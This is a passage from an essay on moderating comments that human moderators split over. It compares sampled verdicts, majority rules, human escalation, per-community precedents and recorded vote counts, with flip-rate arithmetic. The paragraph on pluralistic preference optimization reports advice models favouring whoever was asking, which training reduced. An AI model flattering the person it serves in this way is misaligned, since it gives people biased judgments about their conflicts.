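Always keeping the comment reduces the flip rate to zero, but the system's verdicts are then a Manhattan distance of 0.8 from the soft label. Keeping it 80% of the time gives a flip rate of 32% and a distance of 0.4. No probability of keeping the comment makes both numbers zero. A verdict sampled from the soft label would match that of a randomly chosen moderator 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for always keeping the comment.

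The conflict disappears if the system only has to predict the split, because it can answer "60%" every time, but someone still has to decide whether the comment stays up.

| Way out | Treatment of identical comments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Report the split | Same report | Leaves the decision to someone else |
| Apply a fixed rule, such as removal if at least half would remove | Same verdict, if the forum reuses the recorded vote | The same minority may lose every time |
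| Send the comment to a person | Same verdict only if the first ruling binds later ones | Slow and expensive |
| Let each community keep its own precedents | Same verdict within a community | Different verdicts across communities |

Reusing the recorded vote matters because a new panel may reach a different result. If 40% of all moderators favour removal, a new panel of ten will reach the 50% threshold 37% of the time, so a forum that convened a new panel for each copy would have a flip rate of 46%, almost as high as with sampling. Sending each copy to a randomly chosen moderator would bring the rate back to 48%. Either method helps only if the first ruling becomes a binding precedent.

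Human review also requires a way to find the contested comments. *Knowing When to Escalate* had one model judge 1,000 comments from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression, and justify each verdict. The method combined how much the verdicts agreed with how similar the justifications were. It scored 0.72 at identifying the quarter of comments that divided human annotators most, where 0.5 is chance. Counting the model's votes alone scored 0.66, so the justifications helped. The method would still miss many contested comments or send people many easy ones.

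A model's "hard to say" answers are another possible signal. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators read court opinions with the dissents, then answered questions about the opinions. The less the annotators agreed, the more often models answered "hard to say". But in most mismatches between models and annotators, the annotator took a side and the model didn't. A forum that escalated every "hard to say" answer would probably send its staff too many cases.

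Separate precedents work best when the split follows community lines, as it did for the groups in Chen and Zhang's toxicity data. If players and developers had their own channels and each followed its own majority, eight of our ten moderators would get the verdict they prefer in their own channel, compared with six under one rule. The legal equivalent is jurisdiction, which Di Florio and colleagues built into their procedure for conflicting precedents. Separate precedents don't help in a channel that both groups share, and the player and developer who disagree with their own groups still don't get the verdict they prefer in their own channels.

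### A single answer or a preserved split

Supporters of a single answer emphasise predictability and equal treatment. People can follow a rule only if they know how the forum will apply it, and someone whose comment is removed has reason to complain if an identical comment stays up. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) adds that arbitrary verdicts make a consistent policy hard to enforce and can hide excessive removals.

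The other side replies that a majority rule can be predictably unfair. If the same 40% of moderators are outvoted on every insult about developers, their view has no effect, and the developers are worse off than under a lottery. This is a serious objection to simple majorities, but a lottery is a poor remedy because it would leave these insults up 60% of the time and give developers no reason why some stay up and others are removed. An openly chosen jury, or a written exception for attacks on named employees, would protect developers more reliably and still treat identical comments alike.

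The people affected could also be given a veto. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models that advise people on personal conflicts. A model simulated whether each person affected would accept a reply, then learned to prefer replies that nobody vetoed. One test presented each conflict twice, told once from each side. The model cleared both narrators of blame in 62.9% of pairs before training and 26.6% afterwards. Considering several viewpoints can therefore make verdicts more consistent, at least when the model had been favouring whoever was asking. If the players veto removing our comment and the developers veto keeping it, the forum needs a third option, such as hiding the comment behind a warning.

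The other argument for preserving the split is that it shows how uncertain the judgment was. A precedent decided by six votes to four deserves less weight than a unanimous one, and a moderator who sees only "keep" can't tell which kind it is. A count from ten people is too noisy to mean much, which is a reason to record the number of votes along with the percentage. Courts publish dissents without giving up binding judgments, though those who prefer a single answer may still object that publishing the count invites endless appeals. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) built a dataset from judges' divided votes at the European Court of Human Rights, but models' predictions matched those votes only to a limited degree.

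Most of the arguments for preserving the split are about what to record, while the arguments for a single answer are about what to decide. Our forum could store all ten votes with their reasons, leave every copy of the comment up for now, and put the question to a larger panel if developers continue to object. If that panel voted for removal, its ruling would apply to every later copy.
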